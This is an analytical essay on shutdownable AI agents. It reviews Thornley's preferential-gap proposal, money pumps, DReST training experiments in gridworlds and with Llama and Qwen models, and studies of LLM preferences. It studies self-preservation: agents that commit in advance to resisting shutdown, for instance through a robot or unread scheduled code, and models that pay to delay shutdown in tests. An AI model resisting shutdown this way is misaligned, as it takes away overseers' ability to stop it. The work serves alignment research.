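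Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf if the coin lands tails, reducing that 80% to 20%. (Thornley's text says heads at this point, but his figures fit only tails.)

| Option | Average in a life of two timesteps | Average in a life of three timesteps |
|---|---|---|
| Don't interfere | $2 | $2.50 |
| Build the robot | $2 | $3.33 |

If the robot costs nothing, Neutrality requires the agent to build it. The robot raises the average by making the lucrative life of three timesteps more common, though it doesn't improve either life of that length.

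Thornley points out that the agent has to bind itself, or something it controls, before it learns how the coin landed. Once the coin has landed tails, resisting shutdown would only leave it worse off at each length, so it would allow shutdown. He gives three reasons why this is unlikely to cause much trouble in practice.

One is that commitments cost something. The agent doesn't build the robot if it costs $1, but it will if the robot costs less than about 42 cents. This is because, under Neutrality+, building the robot adds 83 cents to the total, and the agent has to subtract the price at both lengths. People can discourage commitments by making them expensive, but they would have to do this for every commitment the agent might find, and charge more for those that increase the average by more.

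Thornley also expects the cheapest way of making a commitment to be an obvious one. In his example, the agent can build the robot secretly, with a 1% chance of immediate shutdown, or save 50 cents by building it openly, with a 99% chance. A neutral agent builds it openly, because it won't pay even 50 cents to make immediate shutdown less likely. People can then notice the robot and shut the agent down. This is an advantage over an agent that wants to survive. But it assumes that secrecy costs extra, and for a software agent, the cheapest equivalent of the robot might be a few lines of scheduled code that nobody reads.

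The remaining reason is that the agent can manage the news better by shutting itself down unless the news is very good. In the coin example, suppose the agent can arrange, for free, a 99% chance that heads will lead to shutdown after the second timestep. Nearly all its lives of three timesteps are then the lucrative ones, so their average rises to $4.86 without any resistance. Adding the robot would raise that average only to $4.96, so the agent would now pay only about 5 cents for the robot. Thornley concludes that such agents would resist shutdown, if at all, only after the very best news.

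He calls this outcome fairly benign, and it is better than having an agent that often resists. But an agent that switches itself off whenever its prospects are mediocre would be of little use, so developers would want to train away this behavior, which would make the robot worth more again. The very best news might also be that the agent has become powerful or has found a huge opportunity, which is when people might most need to stop it.

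Thornley gives the same replies to the worry that money pumps will lead the agent to change its preferences. An agent that came to prefer Y to X would no longer fall for either pump in this section, but it would resist shutdown. He points to the effort such a change would take and the chance that people would notice. He also argues that the most attractive change would make the agent shut itself down after all but the best news, which again replaces a safety problem with a loss of usefulness.

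### When sticking to the plan means resisting shutdown

Thornley relies on resolute choice to argue that an agent can keep its gaps and avoid exploitation. He doesn't rely on it for Independence, and there is a good reason not to, although he doesn't discuss it. Before the coin toss, the agent's best plan is to take Y on tails, so an agent that always stuck to its plans would resist shutdown whenever the coin landed tails. It wouldn't need to build a robot or pay anyone to remove its other options, because its resoluteness would bind it to the plan.

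This undermines Thornley's reply that an agent must give something up to commit itself, and his claim that an agent unable to bind itself will allow shutdown whatever the news is. Both depend on the agent being free to abandon its plan after the toss. The Caprice Rule and DSM leave it free to do so, because they require the agent to stick to a plan only when it doesn't prefer to do something else. On tails, the agent prefers X to Y, so it drops the plan and allows shutdown.

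The table compares three kinds of agent that satisfy Neutrality+. It gives what each does in the two pumps if the coin lands tails.

| Agent | Two-payment pump | Gustafsson's pump |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | Pays twice and allows shutdown | Pays nothing and allows shutdown |
| Foresighted, and resolute only about ties | Pays nothing and allows shutdown | Pays once and resists |
| Fully resolute | Pays once and resists | Pays nothing and resists |

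The fully resolute agent does best by its own standards, because it always gets the plan it preferred at the start. In the two-payment pump, it pays 10 cents for a plan it considers worth more than that, and then keeps to it. *On The Independence Axiom* recommends this kind of agent. But it resists shutdown in both pumps, so it is the worst of the three for anyone who wants to switch it off.

Gustafsson would call this agent irrational, but an irrational agent can still resist shutdown. His discussion of agents that remove their own options is more useful. He compares them to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. Gustafsson treats binding oneself as a separate action, not as part of making a plan, so it can have a cost. If the cost is high enough, a rational agent won't bind itself. Thornley's reply about costs works in the same way,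 but only if making a plan doesn't already bind the agent.

Developers should therefore want an agent that is resolute about ties but gives up a plan when it prefers something else. Such an agent can refuse A− after turning down A, and it allows shutdown if the coin lands tails and it hasn't bound itself. Gustafsson's pump can still exploit it. That may be an acceptable loss for an agent that handles small sums, but people would have to watch for the commitments it makes along the way. It may also be hard to train an agent to follow through on one kind of plan and not the other, since following through on either would look like reliability in most situations.

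### What happens to Petersen's guarantees

Petersen's guarantees for trees without chance events don't depend on Independence. But a deployed POST-agent always faces chance events, since at least the timing of shutdown is uncertain. For trees with chance events, Petersen relied on two further assumptions: stable preferences between plans and averaging over contingencies.

A neutral agent violates both. It prefers the plan for Y before the toss and the plan for X once the coin has landed tails, so its preferences between plans change. It also violates the averaging assumption in the same example. Suppose we give Z a tiny chance of a short life worth $1, so that it has a score at both lengths. X then scores 7, Y scores 6 and Z scores 2. Averaging over the coin toss gives 4.5 for the plan with X and 4 for the plan with Y, so an agent that valued plans this way would plan for X. The neutral agent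 plans for Y because it combines all its long lives into one average before it adds up the lengths.

DSM therefore can't protect such an agent the way it protects one with stable preferences. In the two-payment pump, a DSM agent that doesn't predict its own choices first pays to switch to Y. After tails, it prefers X even at a cost of another 10 cents, so DSM has no tie to break and the agent pays again.

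An agent that combines DSM with Neutrality+ can therefore lose money however the coin lands. Petersen hadn't yet worked out a formal account of such combinations. Such an account would have to specify how the agent handles plans that it preferred when it made them but no longer prefers, without letting the agent commit itself to resisting shutdown.

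## How agents are trained to choose randomly between lifespans

The arguments so far depend on the agent already having preferential gaps between lives of different lengths. Developers would have to create those gaps through training, but the usual training method leads an agent to settle on one option.

### Why ordinary training leaves no gaps

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and gradually does more of whatever earns them. Its *policy* sets the probability of each action in each situation. The standard model, the *Markov decision process*, assumes that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and the agent's action. If there are finitely many states and actions, and the agent can see which state it is in, at least one deterministic policy is optimal.

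If an optimal policy chooses at random in some state, its expected total reward from that state is an average of the expected totals for each action. An average can't be higher than the highest value in it, so the agent loses nothing by always taking the best action instead.

Under the behavioural definition of preference, an agent that always takes a long life over a short one prefers the long life. Choosing at random is optimal only between actions with exactly equal expected rewards, and the agent is then indifferent between them, because adding one coin to either option would make it the better one. Ordinary rewards put every life on a single scale, as a utility function does, so they give the agent no reason to develop preferential gaps.

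### Hiding the agent's past choices

This result depends on the agent seeing everything that affects its reward. Suppose an agent faces the same choice twice and earns a reward only if it chooses differently the second time. If it remembers its first choice, it can pick the long life and then the short one, without any randomness. If it doesn't, the two occasions look the same to it, so a deterministic policy makes the same choice both times and earns nothing. Tossing a coin each time earns the reward half the time, which is the best such an agent can do.

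In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) base a training method on this effect. The agent plays through the same environment many times. Each run is a *mini-episode*, and the whole series is a *meta-episode*. The reward in a mini-episode depends on which trajectory-lengths the agent chose earlier in the series, but the agent can't tell from its observations what it chose or how many runs it has already played.

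They call the reward function *Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories*, or DReST. In their experiments the agent collects coins, and in mini-episode *i* a coin of value *c* earns:

reward = *λ*^(*N* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*

- *λ* is a constant between 0 and 1, which they set to 0.9.
- *N* is the number of earlier mini-episodes in the series in which the agent chose the same length as now.
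- *k* is the number of lengths available.
- *m* is the greatest total value of coins that the agent could collect in a life of the chosen length.

The fraction *c*/*m* equals 1 whenever the agent does as well as it can for its chosen length, so it is no higher for a long life with many coins than for a short life with few. Both *c* and *m* can include the usual small discount for coins collected later. The exponent in the other factor is the number of times the agent has already chosen that length, minus the (*i* − 1)/*k* times it would have chosen it if it had spread its choices evenly. Choosing an overused length therefore reduces the reward, and choosing a neglected one increases it.

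The table gives the calculated reward for different policies over four mini-episodes. It assumes two lengths, *λ* = 0.9, and an agent that always collects as much as it can for the length it chooses. The figures for random policies are averages.

| Policy | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always long | 1 | 0.949 | 0.900 | 0.854 | 3.70 |
| Long with probability 0.7 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.986 | 0.980 | 3.96 |
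| Toss a fair coin | 1 | 1.001 | 1.003 | 1.004 | 4.01 |
| Alternate long and short | 1 | 1.054 | 1 | 1.054 | 4.11 |

An agent earns more reward by alternating between the two lifespans than by tossing a fair coin to choose between them, but it can alternate only if it knows which one it chose last time. Without that knowledge, its best policy here is to toss the coin.

### What the theorem says and where it fails

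Thornley and colleagues state a general theorem that if a meta-episode has more than one mini-episode, any policy that maximises the expected total reward is "maximally useful" and "maximally neutral". A maximally useful agent collects as much as possible for whichever length it chooses, and a maximally neutral agent chooses every available length with equal probability.

The claim about usefulness is easy to prove. The factor that depends on past choices is always positive, so collecting more coins earns more reward whatever the agent did before. The proof for neutrality starts with a policy that chooses one length more often than another, then evens out the two probabilities one mini-episode at a time. The argument is that each change raises the expected total reward.

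This second argument fails for long meta-episodes. With *λ* = 0.9 and 64 mini-episodes, the settings of the main experiment, an agent that tosses a fair coin earns 66.9 on average, while one that chooses the long life 70% of the time earns 67.6. Because the second agent chooses the short life less often, the bonus for choosing it becomes large, and the agent still collects that bonus 30% of the time. The proof assumes that making the odds more even in one mini-episode can't reduce the rewards in later ones, but it can, because it shrinks this bonus.

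The error matters little at these settings. Always choosing one length earns only 18.8, so the reward still strongly favours mixing. A fair coin is best with 32 mini-episodes, but with 128, choosing one length 90% of the time would earn about four times as much as tossing a fair coin. The theorem therefore holds only if the series is short enough, and the maximum length depends on *λ*.

The agents in the experiments nevertheless ended up choosing each length with nearly equal probability. This is probably because training credits each choice mainly with the reward from its own mini-episode. When an agent chooses one length more often, the other earns more reward, so this kind of training makes the agent choose the other more often until the odds are about equal.

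### Coins, walls and a button

The experiments take place in *gridworlds*, small grids of squares in which an agent moves up, down, left or right. In the main example, the run ends after four moves unless the agent steps on a "shutdown-delay button", which adds four more. The grid contains coins worth 1, 2 and 3. The best the agent can do is collect the coin worth 2 in a short life or the coin worth 3 in a long one.

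Thornley and colleagues measure two things:

- *Usefulness* is the expected fraction of the available coin value that the agent collects, where "available" means available in a life of the length it chose. For each length, we multiply the agent's probability of choosing it by the fraction it collects in lives of that length, and then add the results.
- *Neutrality* here means the Shannon entropy of the agent's choice of length, −Σ *P*(*l*) log₂ *P*(*l*), where *P*(*l*) is the probability of length *l*. With two lengths it is 1 for even odds, about 0.47 for a 90/10 split, and 0 if the agent always chooses the same length.

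This measure of neutrality differs from the Neutrality condition, despite the shared name. An agent can score 1 on the measure by choosing randomly when each option guarantees a particular lifespan, yet still give something up to change the odds in a lottery over lifespans.

The training algorithm is a simple version of REINFORCE, which keeps a table of action probabilities for every observation and raises the probability of actions that led to high rewards. Many other algorithms estimate the value of each action and take the one with the highest estimate, so they normally can't learn to choose randomly. Turning those estimates into probabilities wouldn't solve the problem, because the agent would also keep some chance of taking bad actions, and a POST-agent has to choose randomly only between lifespans.

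They trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward equal to the value of the coins, each for 131,072 mini-episodes.

| Reward | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.936 | 0.199 |
| DReST | 0.900 | 0.995 |

The agents with ordinary rewards nearly always pressed the button and took the coin worth 3. The DReST agents pressed it about half the time, then took the coin worth 3 if they had pressed it and the coin worth 2 if they hadn't.

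Eight other gridworlds gave similar results. In one, the choice between lifespans is spread over many moves, and the agent's overall odds were still near even without a 50-50 choice at any particular square. In another, the most valuable coin is far away, and neither kind of agent learned to reach it. The DReST agents were still close to neutral there, so an agent can learn to choose randomly between lifespans without learning to do its task well.

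DReST could have made training much slower, since each reward depends on earlier mini-episodes. But the DReST agents became useful in about as many mini-episodes as the others. Thornley and colleagues say this is because each mini-episode teaches the agent about both coins and lengths.

### When the best possible result is unknown

To calculate *m*, the trainers have to know how much the agent could achieve at each length. That is easy in a small grid, but nobody could calculate it exactly for, say, a long programming task.

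Thornley and colleagues therefore ran a test without dividing by *m*. One length offered a coin worth 1, and the other a coin whose value they varied from 0.01 to 100. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as the second coin was worth between 0.1 and 10, so a rough estimate of *m* may be enough. An agent that splits its choices about 89/11 still scores 0.5. They argue that this is acceptable because the case for Neutrality requires only that the agent choose at random, not with even odds.

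Lowering *λ* would widen the range by penalising repetition more heavily, as would longer meta-episodes. But in a test of 40 combinations, low values of *λ* with long meta-episodes made training unstable and the agents less useful, because some rewards became very large. This growth in rewards also causes the problem with the theorem.

### What the usefulness score leaves out

In the main gridworld, an agent that always presses the button can collect 3 every time, while one that presses it half the time collects 2.5 on average. Both have a usefulness of 1, because the score compares each life only with the best life of the same length.

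The score therefore leaves out the "safety tax" that Thorstad objects to, so high usefulness scores don't show that agents lose little performance by satisfying POST. *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, the later paper by Cullen and colleagues, acknowledges that the expected number of coins would be closer to the ordinary meaning of usefulness.

Its defence is that an agent that maximised expected coins would have to prefer some lifespans to others. Thornley expects Neutrality+ to make deployed agents useful in the ordinary sense, but it wouldn't recover the value of useful extra time. Nobody has yet tested how well such agents perform by an unadjusted measure.

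### Neural networks in unfamiliar gridworlds

A table of probabilities gives an agent no guidance in a grid it has never seen, so Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on 976 gridworlds and tested them on others. They used two common algorithms, PPO and A2C, with 32 mini-episodes in each meta-episode. The figures are averages over five training runs of 100 million moves.

| Algorithm and reward | Usefulness in training | Usefulness in new grids | Neutrality in training | Neutrality in new grids |
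|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary | 0.947 | 0.667 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.886 | 0.742 | 0.845 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary | 0.911 | 0.635 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.921 | 0.742 | 0.839 | 0.769 |

The DReST agents did better in new grids than the agents trained with ordinary rewards, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that choosing randomly kept the DReST agents from memorising the training grids. That is plausible, but the comparison somewhat favours DReST. For PPO, the researchers tried 48 combinations of settings with DReST and 18 with ordinary rewards, and the ordinary agents used the network design chosen for DReST.

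The DReST agents' neutrality in new grids depended heavily on the variety of the training set. After 20 million moves, PPO agents trained on 34 distinct grids scored 0.524. Adding rotated and reflected copies raised this to 0.695, and adding shifted copies as well raised it to 0.805. The copies contain no new kinds of problem, so a trainer can get some of the benefit with little extra work.

Training time was again not a problem. DReST uses each grid 32 times before moving on, so its agents see fewer different grids in the same number of moves. Even so, the DReST agents overtook the ordinary agents in new grids within 10 million moves.

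An average neutrality of about 0.75 could mean that the agents mixed unevenly in every grid, or that they mixed well in most grids and always chose the same length in the rest. The second possibility would be worse, because POST allows no exceptions.

### Language models

The same researchers first tried DReST on a language model, Llama-3.2-3B, using written descriptions of gridworlds. The model could collect a less valuable coin in a short life, or press a button and reach a more valuable one. The coins were worth between 1 and 25 in training and between 30 and 55 in the test.

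In 1,000 test choices, a model trained with ordinary rewards took the long life and the better coin every time. The DReST model took the best long life 436 times and the best short life the other 564 times. Its average neutrality was 0.966. It became fairly useful almost as quickly as the ordinary model but took much longer to reach the maximum score.

The model gave odd explanations for its choices. It justified choosing the long life by noting that the button gives access to a better coin, but sometimes justified choosing the short life by writing that pressing the button would bring no immediate advantage in collecting coins. The prompt asked for an answer before any reasoning, so these explanations are probably weak evidence of how the model chose.

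Cullen and colleagues later moved to larger models and more ordinary tasks. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 2,048 prompts covering 40 kinds of task. In one task, the model writes a policy memo. It can score 7 or 6 if it keeps to the default time, and 10 or 8 if it asks for more time. The trained model should choose at random between the 7 and the 10, the higher score for each length of time.

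*Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports that on 500 test prompts about other kinds of task, Qwen's average probability of choosing a long life fell from 0.995 to 0.487, and Llama's from 0.789 to 0.502. Both models reached a neutrality above 0.99 and a usefulness of 1.000. One pass through the training prompts, with 32 runs for each, was enough. The paper didn't compare these models with ones trained on the same prompts with ordinary rewards, so we don't know how much extra training DReST required.

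These results are strong, but the skill tested is narrow. The prompts state the length of each life and the quality of each outcome, and the model chooses from a list. An agent doing real tasks would have to recognise for itself which of its actions affect how long it runs.

### Whether the mixing survives a sweetening

Random choice alone doesn't distinguish a gap from indifference. We also need to know whether the agent keeps choosing at random after one option improves.

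Thornley and colleagues use results from two of their gridworlds to argue that DReST agents can have preferential gaps. In one, the agents choose at random between coins worth 1 in a short life and 1 in a long life. In the other, they choose at random between coins worth 1 in a short life and 2 in a long life, and they reliably take the 2 over a 1 in a long life. An agent that did all of this would have a gap, because improving the long life would not make the agent prefer it. But they trained separate agents for each grid, so no single agent showed the whole pattern. They expected that one agent trained in both grids would.

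The later Llama-3.2-3B experiment comes closer, because one model faced many different pairs of coins. If the model were indifferent between a coin worth 40 in a short life and one worth 45 in a long life, it would reliably choose a coin worth 50 in a long life over the 40. Instead, it chose at random between short and long lives across almost the whole range of values. Its neutrality averaged 0.966, so at most about 7% of the test prompts can have scored below 0.5. When it chose a long life, it always took the better coin.

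This is good evidence of gaps by the behavioural definition, at least for choices in this format. A more direct test would take a single pair of lives, improve one of them in small steps, and check the odds after each step. It would also try improving the short life, since the long life always had the better coin in this experiment. Neither paper includes such a test.

### Whether random choice leads to a refusal to pay

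An agent that chooses randomly between guaranteed lifespans might still give something up to change the odds in a lottery over lifespans. Thornley and colleagues argue that a competent agent wouldn't, because it could get the same odds without giving anything up.

Suppose an agent faces two situations equally often. In one, it chooses freely between a short life and a long one, and picks each half the time. In the other, the chance of a long life is 40%, but the agent can give up a paperclip to raise it to 70%. If it gives up the paperclip, it gets a long life 60% of the time overall. It could get the same 60% and keep the paperclip by choosing the long life 80% of the time when the choice is free. Any agent that violates ILPACS, the condition against costly shifts, provably has a better policy of this kind available.

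The argument requires the agent to face both situations. According to Thornley, a deployed agent never chooses freely between lives whose length is certain, so it would have no free choice to adjust. The argument therefore gives a reason to expect that training with both situations would discourage such payments, but we can infer less from it about what a deployed agent stands to gain.

The experiments give some direct evidence. In an early test, Llama-3.2-3B could give up coins to influence a human overseer and make a later shutdown more likely. It did so in 91% of cases with ordinary training and 47% with DReST. But 47% is close to the 50% we would expect if DReST had only taught the model to answer two-option questions at random.

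The larger models did better. In the lottery tests described earlier, their average probability of paying to delay shutdown ended up too far below one half for random answering to explain. Cullen and colleagues also ran three control tests of 200 prompts each, to see whether the models were responding to the cost:

| Effect of influencing shutdown | Qwen after DReST | Llama after DReST |
|---|---|---|
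| Better at each length | Favours influencing | Reluctant |
| No cost at either length | Close to even odds | Reluctant |
| Worse at each length and on average | Weakly against | Against |

Qwen's choices follow the pattern that Neutrality predicts, but only weakly. Llama seems to have learned a broader reluctance to influence shutdown. This reluctance is safer in these tests, but it violates Neutrality, which requires an agent to influence shutdown when doing so is better at every length. Llama's results are also weaker evidence for the theory, since its low rate of paying may have little to do with the cost.

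### An untested money pump

None of these experiments puts an agent through a money pump, but we can work out from the reward formula what DReST would encourage if a whole pump took place inside one mini-episode.

Leaving aside the factor for past choices, A and B both earn 1 in the souring pump, but A− earns only 4/5, because it gives 4 paperclips when the agent could have had 5 in a life of that length. In the sweetening pump, A+ and B both earn 1, while A earns only 5/6. An agent that did well in training would therefore refuse A− after turning down A, and take B as a step towards A+, but it would still choose at random between the best short life and the best long one. These are the results the Caprice Rule allows.

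So DReST can penalise dominated results without giving the agent a reason to prefer one lifespan. But the agent must be able to tell whether it has already turned down A. If its only options are B and A−, both earn full reward, so it should mix between them. If it could have had A, it should always keep B. The gridworld agents observe their position and the remaining coins, which may or may not show what they have passed up.

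Developers would therefore have to hide the agent's choices in earlier mini-episodes while letting it remember its choices in the current one. This is easy when each run starts with no memory of earlier runs, as in these experiments. It would be harder with an agent that keeps notes between tasks, because the notes it uses to avoid A− could also record which length it chose last time. The agent could then get more reward by alternating between lengths than by choosing at random.

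## Would further training close the gaps?

A short-sighted agent has no motive to complete its preferences, because it doesn't notice what it is missing. But as Wentworth and Lorell suggest, the process that sets its preferences might complete them. For a neural network, that process would be *gradient descent*, the training procedure that adjusts the network's weights in many small steps.

In his reply, Thornley concedes that gradient descent may make complete preferences hard to avoid, and says he is still trying to work out how big an obstacle this is. But he thinks this is different from the problem money pumps were supposed to show. The traditional argument is that a capable agent will notice that it is losing out and change itself. Here the agent doesn't notice any loss, and the outcome depends on what its training rewards. He adds that human designers are far-sighted too, and can aim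 for incomplete preferences if those keep an agent safe.

### Two pumps and a short-sighted agent

Thornley uses his two sweetening pumps to ask whether a far-sighted optimiser would gain by making a short-sighted agent favour A or B. In the A+ pump, taking B leads to an offer of A+, and in the B+ pump, taking A leads to an offer of B+. The agent gets a dominated result if it takes A in the A+ pump or B in the B+ pump. Let *p* be the probability that it takes A.

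If the pumps are equally likely, the chance of a dominated result is 0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.5 whatever *p* is, so penalising dominated results wouldn't train the agent to favour either option.

Suppose instead that the A+ pump has a probability of 0.6 and the B+ pump 0.4. The chance of a dominated result becomes 0.6*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*), or 0.4 + 0.2*p*. Training can reduce this chance by making the agent favour B, but only from 0.5 for an agent that chooses by coin toss to 0.4 for one that always takes B. An agent that plans ahead takes B in the A+ pump and A in the B+ pump, and never gets a dominated result. So if an optimiser penalises these results heavily, foresight reduces the penalty much more than a fixed ranking does. Another commenter similarly found it strange to imagine an agent that training had thoroughly optimised against dominated results but left short-sighted.

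An agent may not need to plan to get this benefit. Reinforcement learning can credit an early action with rewards that come later, which is how the gridworld agents learned to press a button before collecting a coin. If the agent can observe some sign of which money pump it is in, it can learn to respond differently to each, so it needs a fixed leaning only when the two look the same.

Thornley also warns against judging an agent by how often it gets a dominated result, because losses differ in size. Suppose an agent with complete preferences can take either 5 paperclips or a gamble that gives 1 paperclip, with a 60% chance of an offer of 6 instead. Always taking the gamble gives a dominated result 40% of the time, compared with 60% for always taking the 5, but it averages only 4 paperclips.

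In the two-pump case, the danger for developers is that improvements the agent can't foresee will follow one choice more often than the other. If they usually follow the choice of a long life, training will favour long lives. Developers could balance each such environment with a similar-looking one where the improvement follows a short life, or show the agent in advance which offers it will get.

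### What the reward compares

Balancing the pumps is not enough, however, because gradient descent responds to reward, which puts every outcome on one scale, and not to whether a result is dominated. In the table, A and A+ are one-timestep lives with 5 and 6 paperclips, and B and B+ are two-timestep lives with 7 and 8.

| What training rewards | Best results in the A+ pump | Best results in the B+ pump |
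|---|---|---|
| Avoiding dominated results | A+ or B | A or B+ |
| Making as many paperclips as possible | B | B+ |

If training rewards the total number of paperclips, the agent learns to choose a long life in both pumps, even when they are equally likely. It would learn the same thing from a single choice between A and B, without any pump, so the main threat to the gap is an ordinary reward that favours one lifespan.

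### Ordinary training after the gaps are in place

Suppose developers use DReST to train an agent to choose randomly between lifespans, then train it on other tasks with ordinary rewards. Ordinary rewards give the agent no reason to keep choosing randomly unless the options earn exactly the same reward (see the earlier discussion of Markov decision processes).

A simple model shows how the gap might close. Let *p* now be the agent's probability of choosing a long life, and let *d* be the extra reward that a long life earns. If a single adjustable number sets the log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the basic policy-gradient method changes that number on average by:

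learning rate × *p*(1 − *p*) × *d*

In the policy-memo task from the DReST experiments, the best short life scores 7 out of 10 and the best long life scores 10. If the reward is the score divided by 10, the difference in reward, *d*, is 0.3. With a learning rate of 0.1, an agent that starts out equally likely to choose either life reaches a 90% chance of choosing the long one after about 440 updates, and 99% after about 3,600. A difference one-tenth as large would take ten times as many updates but would still push the agent toward the long life. Real networks have billions of weights that affect many choices at once, so only the direction of the change applies to them, not the number of updates.

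Thorstad points out that the "safety tax" on neutral agents has no upper limit. Later training rewards agents for closing the gap, because closing it avoids this loss. The more an agent could achieve by running longer, the more strongly ordinary rewards favour a preference for running longer.

Ordinary rewards can also directly teach an agent to resist shutdown. In the earlier paperclip case, resisting shutdown produces more paperclips on average than allowing it. An agent trained on this choice with paperclips as its reward learns to give up a paperclip for a better chance of running for a long time.

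Thornley argues in a 2025 paper that training will teach agents not to give up reward to shift probability between options they choose between randomly. This explains why an agent might not make such shifts while it still chooses randomly and its reward favours neither option, but not why it would keep choosing randomly if the reward favoured one.

### Keeping the discount in later training

Developers could avoid this conflict by using DReST throughout. Thornley and colleagues point out that developers can apply its discount for repeated lifespans to any reward function. The summary of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* suggests that AI companies modify the training environments they already planned to use, adding clear ways for the agent to affect how long it runs, such as ending its own run, requesting more time or spending resources to stay on.

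DReST would leave much of ordinary training unchanged, because it changes relative rewards only where the agent has some control over its lifespan. If an environment allows only one lifespan, the agent has chosen that lifespan in every earlier mini-episode, so the exponent in the DReST formula is always zero and the discount factor is always 1. The agent then earns its ordinary reward divided by the best possible score.

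Those cases could still hurt performance a lot. Many tasks take an uncertain number of steps, and a good agent continues until it has finished. If stopping early counts as choosing a short trajectory, DReST trains the agent to leave some tasks unfinished. Developers would have to distinguish finishing a task from being shut down, and resist dropping the discount where it hurts performance most. They would still need a rough estimate of how much the agent could achieve at each trajectory length.

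Developers could also penalise the model for moving away from a reference policy that chooses randomly. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* lists this as a possible alternative to DReST, but it could also protect gaps that DReST has already created. The penalty would have to outweigh any reward the agent could gain by favouring one lifespan, and nobody has yet tested this.

### When the randomness fades

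Training can also reduce randomness without favouring longer lives in particular. A policy's *entropy* measures how unpredictable its choices are, and *entropy collapse* occurs when training makes a policy nearly deterministic too soon. Thornley and colleagues guarded against this even in their small gridworlds by having their agents make half their moves at random at first. This share fell to 0.1% over the first 65,536 mini-episodes.

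In the simple model above, the average change is zero if both lifespans earn the same, but individual updates can move the odds by chance if rewards vary from run to run. Updates become smaller on average as *p* approaches 0 or 1, so an agent that drifts close to certainty may stay there for a long time. Unlike ordinary training, DReST counteracts this by giving a higher reward for the lifespan the agent has chosen less often.

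Less entropy doesn't always mean a smaller gap, though. A language model's entropy covers all its choices, including wording, so it could fall overall while the model still chooses randomly between lifespans. An agent that picks one lifespan 90% of the time can also still have a gap, as long as improving the other option doesn't make the agent reliably choose it. The gap closes if the odds start to depend on how good each life is, or if the agent always chooses the same lifespan. If it always chooses the long life, it has come to prefer every long life to every short one, which is as dangerous as ranking all lives by total paperclips.

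A language model normally gives every possible answer some probability, so it never chooses with complete certainty. Anyone who applies Thornley's behavioural definition to one therefore has to decide how close to certain a choice must be to count as a preference.

### Which preferences are simpler to learn

If later training doesn't cover lifespans, what happens to the gaps depends on how the network generalises. Thornley expects POST to be easy to instil because it is simple. Developers can also easily observe how long a run lasted, so they are unlikely to reward the wrong behaviour. He compares POST to transitivity, which we can also state without describing what people want.

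Critics reply that complete preferences are simpler still. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible needs only one ranking. A POST-agent needs to rank lives of the same length, recognise when two lives differ in length, and choose randomly between them when they do. If it also has to avoid money pumps, it must remember the options it has turned down. It would be easy to build an agent with complete preferences that needs none of this, which fits the earlier comment that agents with gaps lack only a tie-breaking function.

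These claims are compatible, because Thornley is comparing POST with full alignment and with a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown. POST could be simpler than either and still be more complicated than maximising paperclips. The comparison with complete preferences matters more for whether gaps survive, and there the critics seem to have the better case. But a preference for simple rules has most influence when several rules fit the training data, so it should matter less if developers keep including choices between lifespans.

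A rule that is simple to state may also be hard for a network to learn. "Choose randomly between lifespans" is a short instruction, but an agent has to recognise lifespans in many situations to follow it. Thorstad, criticising a different theorem about shutdown, argues that trained models apply what they have learned to new situations that resemble familiar ones. For example, a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes will probably not steal an albino snake either. This gives some hope that the gaps would generalise, but a model could equally learn from later tasks that having more time is valuable and apply that elsewhere. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* leaves it to future work to test whether POST generalises better than other safety conditions.

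### What existing language models prefer

There is some evidence that language models' preferences become more complete as the models grow. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They had 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models choose between pairs of these by answering "A" or "B". Each pair appeared in both orders, to separate a preference between the outcomes from a habit of picking the first option.

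Larger models were more decisive and gave more consistent answers when the framing changed. In the largest models, preferences were cyclic in fewer than 1% of sampled triples. Larger models' choices also fit a single set of utilities better. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the greater decisiveness as a form of emerging completeness.

But decisiveness is a rough measure of completeness, because an even split between two outcomes in the forced choice can reflect either indifference or a preferential gap.

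An agent's preferences can fit a utility model well and still contain some gaps. Mazeika and colleagues use a *Thurstonian* model, in which each outcome's utility varies around an average, with its own spread. Suppose A averages 5 and A+ averages 6, both with a spread of 0.2, while B averages 5.5 with a spread of 20. The model then predicts that A+ beats A more than 99.9% of the time but that B beats either one about half the time, which looks like a preferential gap.

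POST would be harder to hide in this way, because a POST-agent also reliably chooses B+ over B. If B has a very wide spread, B+ needs a far higher average to beat it reliably, and would then reliably beat A too. A Thurstonian model would therefore be a poor fit for the full pattern of clear preferences within each length and random choices between lengths.

Utility functions fit the choices of more recent models well. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the procedure with seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, and with outcomes about religion, animals, countries and policy. The fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of choices not used in the fitting, and at least 88.9% for every model and topic. If the models had chosen at random in half the comparisons, no ranking could have predicted more than about 75% on average. These models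 therefore don't have anything like POST's pattern across the outcomes tested.

However, the same paper reports a gap between the models' fitted utilities and their behaviour. A model's answers about which state of the world it would prefer may not predict what it will work towards. *Utility Engineering* is therefore weaker evidence of how an agent would act when it could delay its own shutdown.

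Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) found less consistency when they asked models for amounts. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, models judged how much a person would pay for different items. If the person would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, a payment of $10 should make up for exchanging the first for the second. The models' answers departed from this pattern enough that no single utility function could faithfully summarise them. But the models were judging other people's preferences, and inconsistent numbers are not the same as preferential gaps.

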